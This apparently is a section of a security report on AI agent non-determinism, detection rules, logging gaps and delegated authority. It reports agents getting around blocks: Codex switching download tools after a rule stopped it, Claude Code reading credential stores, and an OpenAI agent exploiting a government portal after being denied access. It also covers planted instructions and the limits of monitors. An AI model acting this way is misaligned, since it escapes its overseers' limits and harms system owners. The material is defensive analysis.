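The study also doesn't identify what caused the disagreement. The agents searched the live web, runs longer than two minutes counted as wrong, and another model graded the answers. A random choice by the agent, a slow website or inconsistent grading could therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one. The study also used only 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES.

### Tools that never change their answers

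In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) replaced the web with ten simulated tools, such as a calendar, an address book and an e-mail program, that always return the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. Since the tools and the request for each task stayed the same, any variation had to come from the models and the computers that ran them.

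Yagubyan used two measures of consistency between runs. The first compares only the names and order of the tools, and equals 1 if all runs used the same sequence. It averaged 0.87. The second compares the arguments, such as the recipient of an e-mail or the words of a search, and averaged 0.69. Part of this gap arises because two runs that call different tools at the same step score zero for their arguments there. Still, the agents seem to vary less in their sequence of tools than in the arguments they use. The argument score was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and 0.72 for clear ones.

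In 60% of the cases where runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps. This is weak evidence that runs tend to diverge early, because even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average. All runs used a temperature of 1, so the experiment also can't separate the effects of random sampling from those of rounding error.

Agents that used tools in a similar sequence from run to run completed 90.2% of their tasks correctly, compared with 61.2% for less consistent agents. Variation in the tools' arguments had no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. It may be benign for task completion but often isn't for security, because an agent uses the same e-mail tool whether it writes to one colleague or to the whole customer list. This also affects what a detection rule can usefully match.

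### How small chances add up

If an agent has a probability q of making an error at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

`1 − (1 − q)^n`

If an agent has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once in a 50-step job is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Examining a single step therefore makes the agent look much more reliable than it is over the whole job.

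In practice, an agent's steps aren't independent. An agent that misreads its task at the start of a run may make the same mistake at every step, while its other runs contain none. The chance that a run contains an error can therefore range from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, to 50%, if no run contains more than one. The 39% figure is a reasonable guide only if errors arise independently. An agent can also notice and correct some mistakes, but it can't undo others, such as sending an e-mail to a stranger.

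If an agent fails in one run per thousand, a company that uses it 10,000 times a month should expect an average of about ten failures a month, whether or not the runs are independent. If they aren't independent, the failures may cluster, for instance on the day someone changes a form.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. American aviation rules, by comparison, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

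### An agent that always repeats itself

Suppose a company removes all the variation it can from its expense agent. It runs the agent at temperature zero, on a server that rounds the same way for every batch size, with a fixed model version and a frozen copy of the company's files. The same receipts then always produce an identical claim.

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a harness that forced agents through a fixed series of states. Across four combinations of model and task, the harness made behaviour more repeatable in one, less repeatable in two and no different in the fourth. Adding a step that rejected badly formed plans before the agent used any tool made behaviour perfectly repeatable in all four.

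Repeatability guarantees that each input has one result, but the company can predict that result only for receipts it has already tried. When an employee sends in a hotel bill that charges for parking on a separate page, nobody knows what the agent will do until it processes the bill. Afterwards, the company knows how the agent will handle that bill again, but not how it will handle a different one.

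Nobody can test an LLM agent on every possible input. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens, and a single e-mail is much longer than that. An ordinary program also has too many inputs to test, but a programmer can read its code. If a line flags every claim above $100, she knows without testing that the program will flag a claim for $4,312. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in that way, and the model's answer to one wording does not reliably predict its answer to another.

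Joshi and colleagues go further and oppose making models deterministic at all. They argue that a single repeatable answer hides the rare, harmful answers that a model would give if it chose at random. This is a good reason not to test at temperature zero an agent that will later work at a higher temperature. It has less force against the imaginary expense agent, which works under exactly the conditions of its test and never draws those rare answers for the same input. (Temperature zero can have a price of its own. DeepSWE solved 31.4% of its problems at the recommended temperature in Bjarnason and colleagues' simpler harness, and 20.4% at zero.)

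### What an attacker can use

For security, sensitivity to input matters most, because an attacker can choose the input. Someone who plants text in a document can try different wordings until one works, instead of waiting for a rare chance failure. If the agent is perfectly repeatable, that wording will then work every time under the same conditions. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests therefore puts no upper limit on how often such text succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly leave attacks out of their measurements.

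An agent's behaviour can also vary because its surroundings change, and outsiders cause some of these changes. A web page that was harmless during testing can contain an instruction to the agent a week later. A model update can also make old test results obsolete, even if the company using the agent has changed nothing.

Random choice helps an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had the 31.7% success rate of He and colleagues' subagent attack on Claude Code, at least one of ten would succeed about 98% of the time. Random choice also causes honest users to meet rare failures at some steady rate. Rounding has both effects to a smaller degree, and engineers know how to remove it. Its main security problem is that an investigator who replays an incident may not see it happen again.

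Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, a single passed test is weak evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that her agent never breaks a certain rule and that it breaks the rule in one run out of ten. After one passed test, the probability that it never breaks the rule rises from 50% to 52.6%. If the alternative is instead that it breaks the rule in one run out of a thousand, the probability rises to only 50.03%. She learns much more from a failed test, which proves that the agent can break the rule. The number of passes she needs depends on the failure rate she needs to rule out.

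Repeating a test can only reveal failures that occur by chance on that input. The developer who lost 48,000 files could have repeated his agent's first ten jobs a thousand times without learning that it would follow junctions to his live files, unless one of those jobs had required deleting a folder that contained junctions.

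## Why signatures, behavioural rules and content filters misjudge agents

Security vendors often argue that older detection tools fail against agents because agents are unpredictable. Palo Alto Networks, in *Why Traditional Security Fails in the Age of Non-Deterministic AI*, claims that rule-based tools cannot keep up with changes in AI systems. Bo Li, chief executive of Virtue AI, argues in SC Media's *How autonomous AI agents break traditional security tools* that firewalls, endpoint detection and access lists depend on software behaving predictably. Both companies sell products for securing AI, and neither article reports a test of the claim.

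The full argument has four steps:

1. Detection tools compare events with stored patterns.
2. A misused agent can produce the same events as a properly used one.
3. A tool that reads only those events therefore cannot separate misuse from proper use.
4. Agents act differently from run to run, so the stored patterns go stale.

Only the last step involves non-determinism. The argument that one cannot tell misuse from proper use by looking at events would be just as strong if agents were deterministic.

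### Identical events from a repeatable agent

Suppose a detection tool is a function f that takes the recorded events E of a run and returns "alert" or "no alert". Then

`if E(misuse) = E(proper use), then f(E(misuse)) = f(E(proper use))`

John, the new employee with narrow permissions, and an experienced analyst who may open the customer records might both ask the marketing agent, in the same words, why customers leave. If the company has removed every source of variation from the agent, the agent sends the same query both times, and the database logs the same line under the agent's account. A rule that fires on that line raises a false alarm about the analyst, while one that doesn't fire misses John's unauthorized access.

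A more general version allows for agents that do vary:

`odds of misuse after seeing E = odds before × P(E | misuse) / P(E | proper use)`

The events are informative only if the fraction on the right differs from 1. The overlap between the events in misuse and those in proper runs matters more than how much either set varies. A highly variable agent can be easy to monitor if every misuse ends in an event that proper runs never contain, while John's case shows that a perfectly repeatable agent can be impossible to monitor.

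A rule that matches the exact text of a command will miss an agent that writes the command differently next time. Agents in Yagubyan's tests varied more in the arguments they gave their tools than in their choice of tools. This variation doesn't affect a rule about the outcome, such as access to the payroll file.

Whether two runs produce the same events also depends on how much the tool records. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that traces where each value in a tool call came from. If an agent sends a file to an address that came from a web page and not from the user, the record shows this. An attacker can reword the planted instruction but can't easily hide that the address came from the page. On the project's own benchmark, the monitor had to refer only 3.1% of its decisions to a language model, but that figure doesn't measure how often it was right. The method is better suited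 to prompt injection than to the case of the shared company agent, where John typed his question himself and the trace would lead back to an ordinary user's request.

### A week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos, a vendor of endpoint protection, found that coding agents set off its pattern-matching rules. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* counts the Windows machines on which this happened over seven days in June 2026. Sophos groups the rules by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. Rules against credential access accounted for 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules, and rules against suspicious execution of code accounted for 28.8%. Of the hits on silent rules, which record an action without stopping it, 38.5% concerned evasion of defences and 34.0% concerned communication with a remote controller.

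The credential rule that fired most often detects programs using a Windows function to decrypt credentials stored by a browser. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, does this to operate the user's browser. Sophos considers its GStack example almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to fire. In another case, Claude Code closed the browser and ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store. The same record includes a command that listed the contents of Windows' credential manager. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic's documentation warns against.

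OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site, python.org, using certutil, a Windows certificate tool that intruders often use to fetch malware. A Sophos rule blocked it. After about ten minutes and several variations on the command, Codex switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool known for the same misuse, and a different rule blocked that. Sophos notes that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. Agents now do it routinely because their task is still unfinished, which is also why the agents in Anthropic's tests looked for ways round obstacles.

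One of the rules was more than five years old. Sophos wrote it to catch a text-formatting trick that attackers use to disguise commands for PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. Agents write PowerShell in a similar style, so the rule began to match too much and flag them. Sophos has since narrowed it.

The rules matched the actions they were meant to match, so agents often aren't evading these tools. But an action that once pointed to an intruder may now come from a developer's assistant, and the match alone doesn't show which one was responsible. Sophos could not always tell either. It blocked Cursor from placing a script in the Windows startup folder, where it would have run at every login, but it never saw the script's contents and could not establish its purpose.

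These figures come from one week and one vendor's customers. Sophos published shares but no totals, so the 56.2% could be a few dozen machines or thousands. Sophos also says the shift "is not large yet". Alert records don't include what the rules missed, and Sophos sells the detection engine, so it has an interest in concluding that its rules are "working exactly as designed". The individual cases are more informative than the percentages because they include the commands the agents ran.

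The Hacker News, in its report on the Sophos data, suggests that a company could exempt a known agent from rules about clumsy downloads and oddly formatted commands, but keep the rules about stored credentials for everyone. The report suggests identifying exempt activity by the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. Exempting everything started by Claude Code would be risky, since the exemption would also cover a session that obeys a planted instruction. An exemption for downloads from python.org is safer because it depends on what the agent fetches.

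### One laptop and two explanations

Elastic, which also sells security software, has described a case from July 2026 that its analysts could not resolve. Its software had been flagging programs for tunnels and private networks on a developer's Mac since 20 July. A tunnel here is a connection from a computer to an outside relay that gives a program on the computer a public web address. On 23 July, shells started by Claude Code took a series of steps, each of which can be interpreted in two ways.

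| What Elastic recorded | Innocent reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| A script tried a login page at a temporary public address until it responded, sent a user name and password, and fetched figures on spending | The developer was testing a dashboard | Someone was taking data from an exposed service |
| A tunnel program connected to Cloudflare's free tunnel service | The developer wanted to reach the dashboard from elsewhere | Someone was opening a way into the machine |
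| New LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs automatically, kept the tunnel running | The dashboard had to survive a restart | An intruder wanted lasting access |
| A command searched for related running programs | The developer was checking that everything was up | An intruder was exploring the machine |

The script also printed the Russian word for "check". This could point to a foreign attacker or to a developer who speaks Russian.

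Elastic's tools detected all of this activity. One rule fired on the LaunchAgents, others on the unusual network connections, and another on the search for running programs. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so the analysts had to piece it together. They reached the same machine in two ways, one starting from a web domain's bad reputation and the other from a group of related alerts.

Given a longer history, Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught violations that it missed when it judged each action alone. In the case Elastic describes, the analysts had the sequence of actions but still couldn't decide between the two explanations, because the sequence would look the same under either. Choosing between them requires knowing what the developer had asked Claude Code to do and whether the company allowed it.

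The company would still have had a reason to act under either explanation, because a dashboard that anyone on the internet can try to log into is a risk even if its owner put it there. Elastic therefore advises security teams to treat tunnels and LaunchAgents as serious when a coding agent creates them, and not to close the alerts automatically just because the agent is a trusted program. It gives less weight to an agent starting another program, since agents do this constantly. For example, a shell command that prints Claude Code's own login token looks like credential theft, but Elastic notes that the documentation describes it as expected behaviour.

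### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested the argument about identical events on a related problem. They wanted to find agents that employees run on Windows laptops without the company's approval. They divide what a detector can observe about a program into behaviour, β, and identity, ι. Behaviour covers such things as which processes the program starts and when it opens network connections. Identity covers names, including those of the program's publisher and of the service it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if

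`β(a) = β(b)   but   ι(a) ≠ ι(b)`

A detector that uses only β must give a and b the same answer. If a is an agent and b is an ordinary script, it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial and built a test bench to find out whether it matters in practice.

The bench had 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents (such as a program that queries a model but has no tools), and nine benign workloads. Canale and Soulis ran each one five times on one workstation. The synthetic agents did no real work. Most held an encrypted connection to a model provider or relay and repeatedly sent harmless commands to a shell. Three of the benign workloads were twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted a service with no language model, such as the public index of Python packages.

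Canale and Soulis compared four ways of detecting agents. The first was a list of known agents' file names. The second was a behavioural rule that flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The third was a broader rule that flagged any program meeting those two conditions. The fourth was their own tool, Agent Detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known provider of language models. The table shows what each detector flagged in most of the five runs, with ordinary user rights.

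| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known file names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for interpreters | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins. The fourth false alarm was `npm install`, which web developers run all the time to install packages. Outside the bench, the broader rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and the Windows desktop program. The list of file names matched nothing because all the agents were home-made scripts that no list could have contained.

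Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They changed two of its rules after the bench exposed mistakes, so five of the 21 cases in the table are no longer fair tests. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. With so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects is 74% to 100%. Canale and Soulis also built the twins, so the false-alarm rates of the behavioural rules depend partly on how many twins they included.

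Timing is a more practical weakness. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector has to find the provider's name in Windows' temporary record of recent address lookups. Windows deletes these entries within one to five minutes. In bench tests, the scans began seconds after each agent started, but in normal use Agent Detector scans once an hour. Canale and Soulis scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, and detected it 15 times. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one inside WSL 2, the Linux environment in Windows.

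The experiment shows that two simple behavioural rules can't distinguish an agent from its twin, but it doesn't rule out better rules. Canale and Soulis suggest that a detector might recognise the rhythm in which a model streams its replies, or the short gap between a reply and the next command. Both would count as behaviour under their definition.

Their remedy also doesn't work for misuse. The address of the remote service distinguishes an agent from an installation script, but it can't distinguish John from the analyst, because both use the same agent and the same model. The name of the person who asked would separate them, but the database's log usually lacks it. Vendors have begun to sell tools that connect that name to the logged activity. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026) describes a new product that shows the user's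 request, the assistant and the resulting process in a single graph. Such a record might have let Elastic's analysts look up what the developer had wanted. The description comes from the vendor's launch, however, and includes no test results.

### The label that Copilot ignored

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content for markers such as confidentiality labels and card numbers. An agent that reads a report labelled confidential can write a three-sentence summary that contains neither. The agent may also word the summary differently on each run, so a filter that stores sentences from the report might catch one version and miss the next. In TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Mimecast's chief marketing officer argues that DLP assumes a person is moving a file at human speed.

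A well-documented DLP failure involving an AI assistant had a more ordinary cause, a code error. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat uses a user's e-mail and documents to answer questions. Administrators can set a DLP rule to stop it from using anything labelled confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working in a test with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the contents.

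In early 2026 the rule stopped working for two folders, Sent Items and Drafts, and Copilot summarised messages there even if they carried the confidential label. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft began to deploy a repair within three hours of logging the fault but was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. The Stack suggests that the fault went largely unnoticed for two weeks partly because of the advisory's mild wording, which described Copilot as "improperly summarizing" messages.

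Nothing in the reports suggests that non-determinism played a part. The fault affected particular folders, and Office365ITPros points out that checking Sent Items before release would have been easy. Copilot did not disguise anything either. The company's rule and label were both correct, but Microsoft's code did not apply the rule to the label.

Microsoft told The Stack that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, because the users had written the messages themselves. If so, the users gained no effective privilege, but Copilot did, since it processed messages that administrators had told it to leave alone. The case isn't fully silent escalation, because a check allowed something its policy forbade. It does meet the other half of the definition if, as the reports suggest, Microsoft learned of the fault from customers, not from an alert.

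### Ten thousand alerts for ninety-nine incidents

Even a detector that distinguishes misuse from proper use very well can be impractical if misuse is rare. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, of which 100 involve misuse. The company has a detector that catches 99% of the misused sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Then

`true alerts  = 0.99 × 100     = 99`

`false alerts = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999`

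Fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need 1,683 hours to review all 10,098, or about 17 hours for each misused session found.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits it and finds that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. In this example, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alert. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

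Agents raise the false-alarm rate. As ordinary work comes to include actions that used to be rare, such as decrypting a browser's credentials, more of the 999,900 proper sessions set off an alert. In the extreme case, proper and misused sessions set off the rule at the same rate. The fraction in the odds formula is then 1, and a session with an alert is no more likely to be misuse than a session without one.

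One remedy is to require two alerts before anyone investigates. If the company had a second detector with the same rates, and their mistakes were independent, about 98 misused sessions and 100 proper ones would set off both. About half of the sessions investigated would then be misuse. But detectors' mistakes are often related. If the innocent reading of Elastic's case is correct, the network rules and the LaunchAgent rule both fired because one developer wanted to keep a dashboard online, so the second alert added less evidence than the calculation assumes.

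Another remedy is a narrower rule. Suppose a rule fires on half of the misused sessions and one in 100,000 proper sessions. It would produce 50 true alerts and about 10 false ones. The company would miss 50 incidents, but its analysts could investigate every alert in a day or two. The broader detector flags nearly twice as many incidents, but a team that can't read its 10,000 alerts may end up finding fewer. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) cites an industrial survey that identified the effort of interpreting alerts as a key obstacle to adopting endpoint tools that link events across a system.

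These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 100,000 of the million sessions were misused, the original detector would produce 99,000 true alerts and 9,000 false ones.

### What detection can still do

Elastic and Sophos both advise keeping the rules about serious outcomes even when agents trigger them, and the arithmetic supports this. Few legitimate sessions need to read a credential store or install something that survives a restart, so a rule about those actions can be narrow. If the rule blocks the action, as several of Sophos's did, it also prevents the damage. Elastic's software likewise blocked a Cursor session that tried to dump the contents of a Mac's password store.

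The usual argument also omits tools that flag departures from a behavioural baseline, a record of what is normal for a user or machine, instead of storing patterns of bad behaviour. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* describes systems that build a graph of processes, files and network connections from the operating system's logs and look for links that don't fit the learned pattern. Mimecast's marketing chief thinks the baseline approach transfers well to agents, because a hijacked agent departs from its usual pattern much as a hijacked user account does.

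Others in the industry doubt that existing baselines are adequate for agents. An executive at Exabeam, a behavioural analytics vendor, points out in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that people work at regular hours with a steady set of applications. An agent may legitimately work at three in the morning and contact dozens of services within seconds, so it needs its own baseline. CrowdStrike, another vendor, offers a product that learns what is normal for both an agent and its owner, according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC brings rogue AI under control*. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, gives this approach some support from outside the vendors. It reports that monitoring what agents do holds up better than filtering their prompts, but finds that the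 methods do little to enforce privilege limits.

A baseline should work best when misuse makes the agent do something new. If a planted instruction makes an expense agent send messages to a stranger's address, that address won't appear in the agent's history. John's question is much harder to catch because the marketing agent queries customer records all day. Non-determinism also makes detection harder, in a way the vendors don't spell out. The more an agent's proper runs vary, the wider the range the baseline must accept as normal, and the more a misused run must differ from them to be noticed. A model update can also change the agent's normal behaviour overnight.

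Even a correct alert may come too late. In an August 2026 statement, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that relying on detection alone after an incident would not be enough. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and response plans. He was responding to incidents in which frontier models under evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, but the same timing problem applies to agents in companies, such as the one at PocketOS that deleted the company's live data in nine seconds.

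Many companies have no automatic response in any case. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 11% said their systems stop an overreaching agent without human help. Another 38% rely on someone to approve the action before it goes ahead, and 24% only record it. At a company that only records such actions, an analyst could notice John's query only after John had read the answer.

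## Tracing an action back to the person who asked for it

An analyst who notices John's query in the database log still has to discover that John was behind it. Suppose everyone in his company reaches the marketing agent through one service account, and the company's systems record the following on one morning:

| Time | Identity | Action | Resource | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | marketing-agent | read | customer records, northern region | allowed |
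| 09:14:31 | marketing-agent | read | customer record 8841 | allowed |
| 09:15:02 | marketing-agent | read | sales totals, September | allowed |
| 09:15:20 | marketing-agent | send | e-mail to customer 5120 | allowed |

Every line shows a valid identity and an action that identity is allowed to perform. The first line came from an experienced analyst's question, the second from John's question, the third from a scheduled weekly report, and the fourth from an instruction that customer 5120 hid in a message. An investigator can't tell this from the log. She could compare the times with the agent's chat history, if the company keeps one, but several people may have had conversations open at 09:14, and one question can trigger queries for minutes afterwards.

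*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, warns that ordinary software traces may not be enough to reconstruct which actions an agent took under which delegated authority. If the record doesn't name the person who asked for an action, it may also be unclear who is responsible for it. When an employee approves a payment, the company knows whom to ask about it, but *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to someone.

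### Entries that were never written

A log can also omit an event entirely. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without recording it in the audit log. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that when a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally records that Copilot opened it on that user's behalf. If the user asked for a summary that didn't link to the file, the log didn't show the access. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents undetected. Korman came across the problem by chance while testing a product, so honest users may have caused gaps too.

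The flaw suggests that Copilot's logging depended on whether the answer linked to the file, when it should have depended on whether Copilot opened the file. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled the full repair for 17 August. Korman says the company told him it had no plans to inform customers, who therefore could not know that their older logs might be incomplete. The heise online article *AI assistant* also reported the flaw and Microsoft's silence. Microsoft's reasons come only from Korman's account of their exchange, in which the company declined to issue a public vulnerability number because customers had nothing to install.

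Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examined Microsoft's tool for building agents. It found four kinds of administrative change that left no log entry in August and September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation said they were logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations and published the agent. Outsiders could then have questioned it anonymously, and Copilot's interaction log would not have recorded them either, because it covers only signed-in users. Microsoft fixed all four by October. Datadog, which sells log monitoring, later found that two had become unreliable again, but Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce this.

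### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was blocked from certain information on the Medicare statistics portal and found a way around the block. According to OpenAI's later explanation, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had found how to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

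The access took place between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the government on 10 September by e-mailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the e-mail the following afternoon. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

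The Australian government did not notice the breach in the twelve weeks before OpenAI's e-mail. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's message.

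This was a classical break-in, because the portal denied the agent access and the agent then exploited a flaw. It resembles silent escalation only in that no alert identified it. Better identities for agents would not have helped Services Australia trace it, since the agent presented no credential. OpenAI's records contained the evidence that connected the access to a particular agent and task.

### Two names in one token

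For agents that do log in, a company can repair its log by giving each agent an identity of its own and attaching the requester's identity to every call. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, define a way to do this. In John's case it would work as follows:

1. John signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token that identifies him.
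2. When the marketing agent needs the customer database, its harness sends the server John's token and the agent's own token.
3. The server validates both and decides whether this agent may act for John. His token can include a list of who may.
4. The server issues a new token for the database. In one of the standard's examples, such a token expires after a minute.
5. The database checks the new token and records both names.

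The essential part of the new token is

`sub: John   act: { sub: marketing-agent }`

where "sub" is the person whose authority is in use and "act" is the party using it. The second line of the invented log would then have shown John's name beside the agent's.

The same standard also allows impersonation, in which the harness sends only John's token and receives one that identifies only him. The log then names John, but it is misleading because the database can't distinguish files he opened from files an agent opened while working for him. Similarly, Korman thinks Microsoft is right to log Copilot's reading of a file as a separate type of event, since it would be odd to record that the user had opened the file directly.

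Companies have to choose the two-name version, because the standard makes sending the agent's token optional and lets the server decide whether to put both names in the result. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, says existing standards represent the acting party inconsistently, so companies fall back on their own conventions. Under the draft, every token would separately identify the registered application, the person who gave the authority, and the agent exercising it.

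### Rights that can only shrink

A token with John's name on it lets an investigator find him afterwards. To stop him from reading the record in the first place, the company also needs a rule about rights, and the usual one is intersection:

`allowed = rights(John) ∩ rights(marketing agent)`

The database refuses the request for record 8841 because John does not have permission to open it, even though the agent does. This check also resolves the dilemma of the shared agent. The agent can now hold every right that any of its users needs, because each request can use only the rights that the user making it also has.

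The rule can block legitimate requests. The database would reject an employee's request for her own salary until somebody recorded that she may read her own row. The rule would also have caused trouble for Hardy's compiler, which had to write usage statistics to a file its customers could not access. An agent that keeps its own working files must likewise sometimes act on its own authority alone. The harness should decide which calls use only the agent's authority. If the model decided, a planted instruction could influence the choice and recreate the confused deputy problem.

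Agents also pass work to other agents. If G_0 is the set of rights that the person holds and R_k is the set that the k-th agent holds in its own name, the k-th agent receives

`G_k = G_{k−1} ∩ R_k`

Suppose the experienced analyst asks for a report on lost customers. The marketing agent delegates the research to a data agent, which delegates the chart to a chart agent.

| Party | Rights it holds itself | Rights it has for this job |
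|---|---|---|
| Analyst | read customers, read sales, write reports, approve discounts | all four |
| Marketing agent | read customers, read sales, write reports, e-mail customers | read customers, read sales, write reports |
| Data agent | read customers, read sales, read web logs | read customers, read sales |
| Chart agent | read sales, write reports | read sales |

The chart agent and the analyst can both write reports in their own names, but the data agent can't. The chain therefore loses that right at the second hop, and no later agent can restore it. The chart agent has to return its chart up the chain to the marketing agent, which can still write the report. If John had started the job with only the rights to read sales and write reports, none of the three agents could have opened a customer record for him.

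*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that delegation can widen authority unless an explicit rule prevents it, because a sub-agent may have different tools and memory from the agent that calls it. A company can add other limits to the rule, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists a maximum number of delegation hops, an expiry time, and approval by several people. The sample record for one hop in *AOS* includes the permitted and forbidden actions, an expiry time, and reference numbers for the previous delegation and the original request.

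RFC 8693 suggests this narrowing of a token's scope but leaves the decision to whoever runs the server. Its tokens can carry the whole chain of agents, with each earlier agent nested inside the next, but earlier agents are "informational only" and the receiving system must not consider them in access decisions. The database could log that a request had passed through a suspect agent, but it could not refuse the request for that reason. If an administrator cancels John's token, the agents' tokens derived from it may keep working until they expire, unless the company's software passes the cancellation along.

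### Eight requirements for delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask which existing software would hold up if an attacker fully controlled an agent's model. They derive eight requirements:

1. Anyone checking an agent's authority can trace it, through signatures, to a grant by a person.
2. Each delegation can only narrow that authority.
3. A credential works only for the agent that received it, so a thief can't use it elsewhere.
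4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets change automatically.
6. When someone withdraws authority, every component that checks access learns of it promptly.
7. A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its chain of delegation.
8. Software outside the model decides whether to allow an action.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared three frameworks for building agents, the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and eight other standards for identity and delegation. The numbers in the table refer to their requirements.

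| System | Purpose | Meets | Partly meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | Building agents | none | none |
| MCP authorisation | Connecting agents to tools | 4 | 1, 3, 8 (5, 6 and 7 disputed) |
| OpenID Connect | Signing people in | 4 | 1, 6, 7 |
| OAuth 2.1 | Granting limited access | 4, 8 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Acting for someone else | 1, 4 | 2, 7 |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Giving programs identities | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 6 |
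| Mutual TLS, DPoP | Tying a token to its holder | 3 | none |
| Macaroons | Tokens that holders can only restrict | 1, 2, 8 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Biscuit | Tokens that holders can only restrict | 1, 2, 8 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |

The paper gives conflicting ratings for the MCP row. Its comparison of frameworks gives MCP partial credit for requirements 5 and 6 and none for 7, while its comparison of standards gives MCP no credit for 5 and 6 and partial credit for 7.

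Token exchange, SPIFFE and Biscuit would together meet six of the eight requirements, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine such components when one agent delegates to another. Nothing in the table fully meets requirement 6 or requirement 7, which is the log that an investigator needs. The three frameworks are rated on their default settings, so a developer can add what is missing, and none is presented as an authorisation system.

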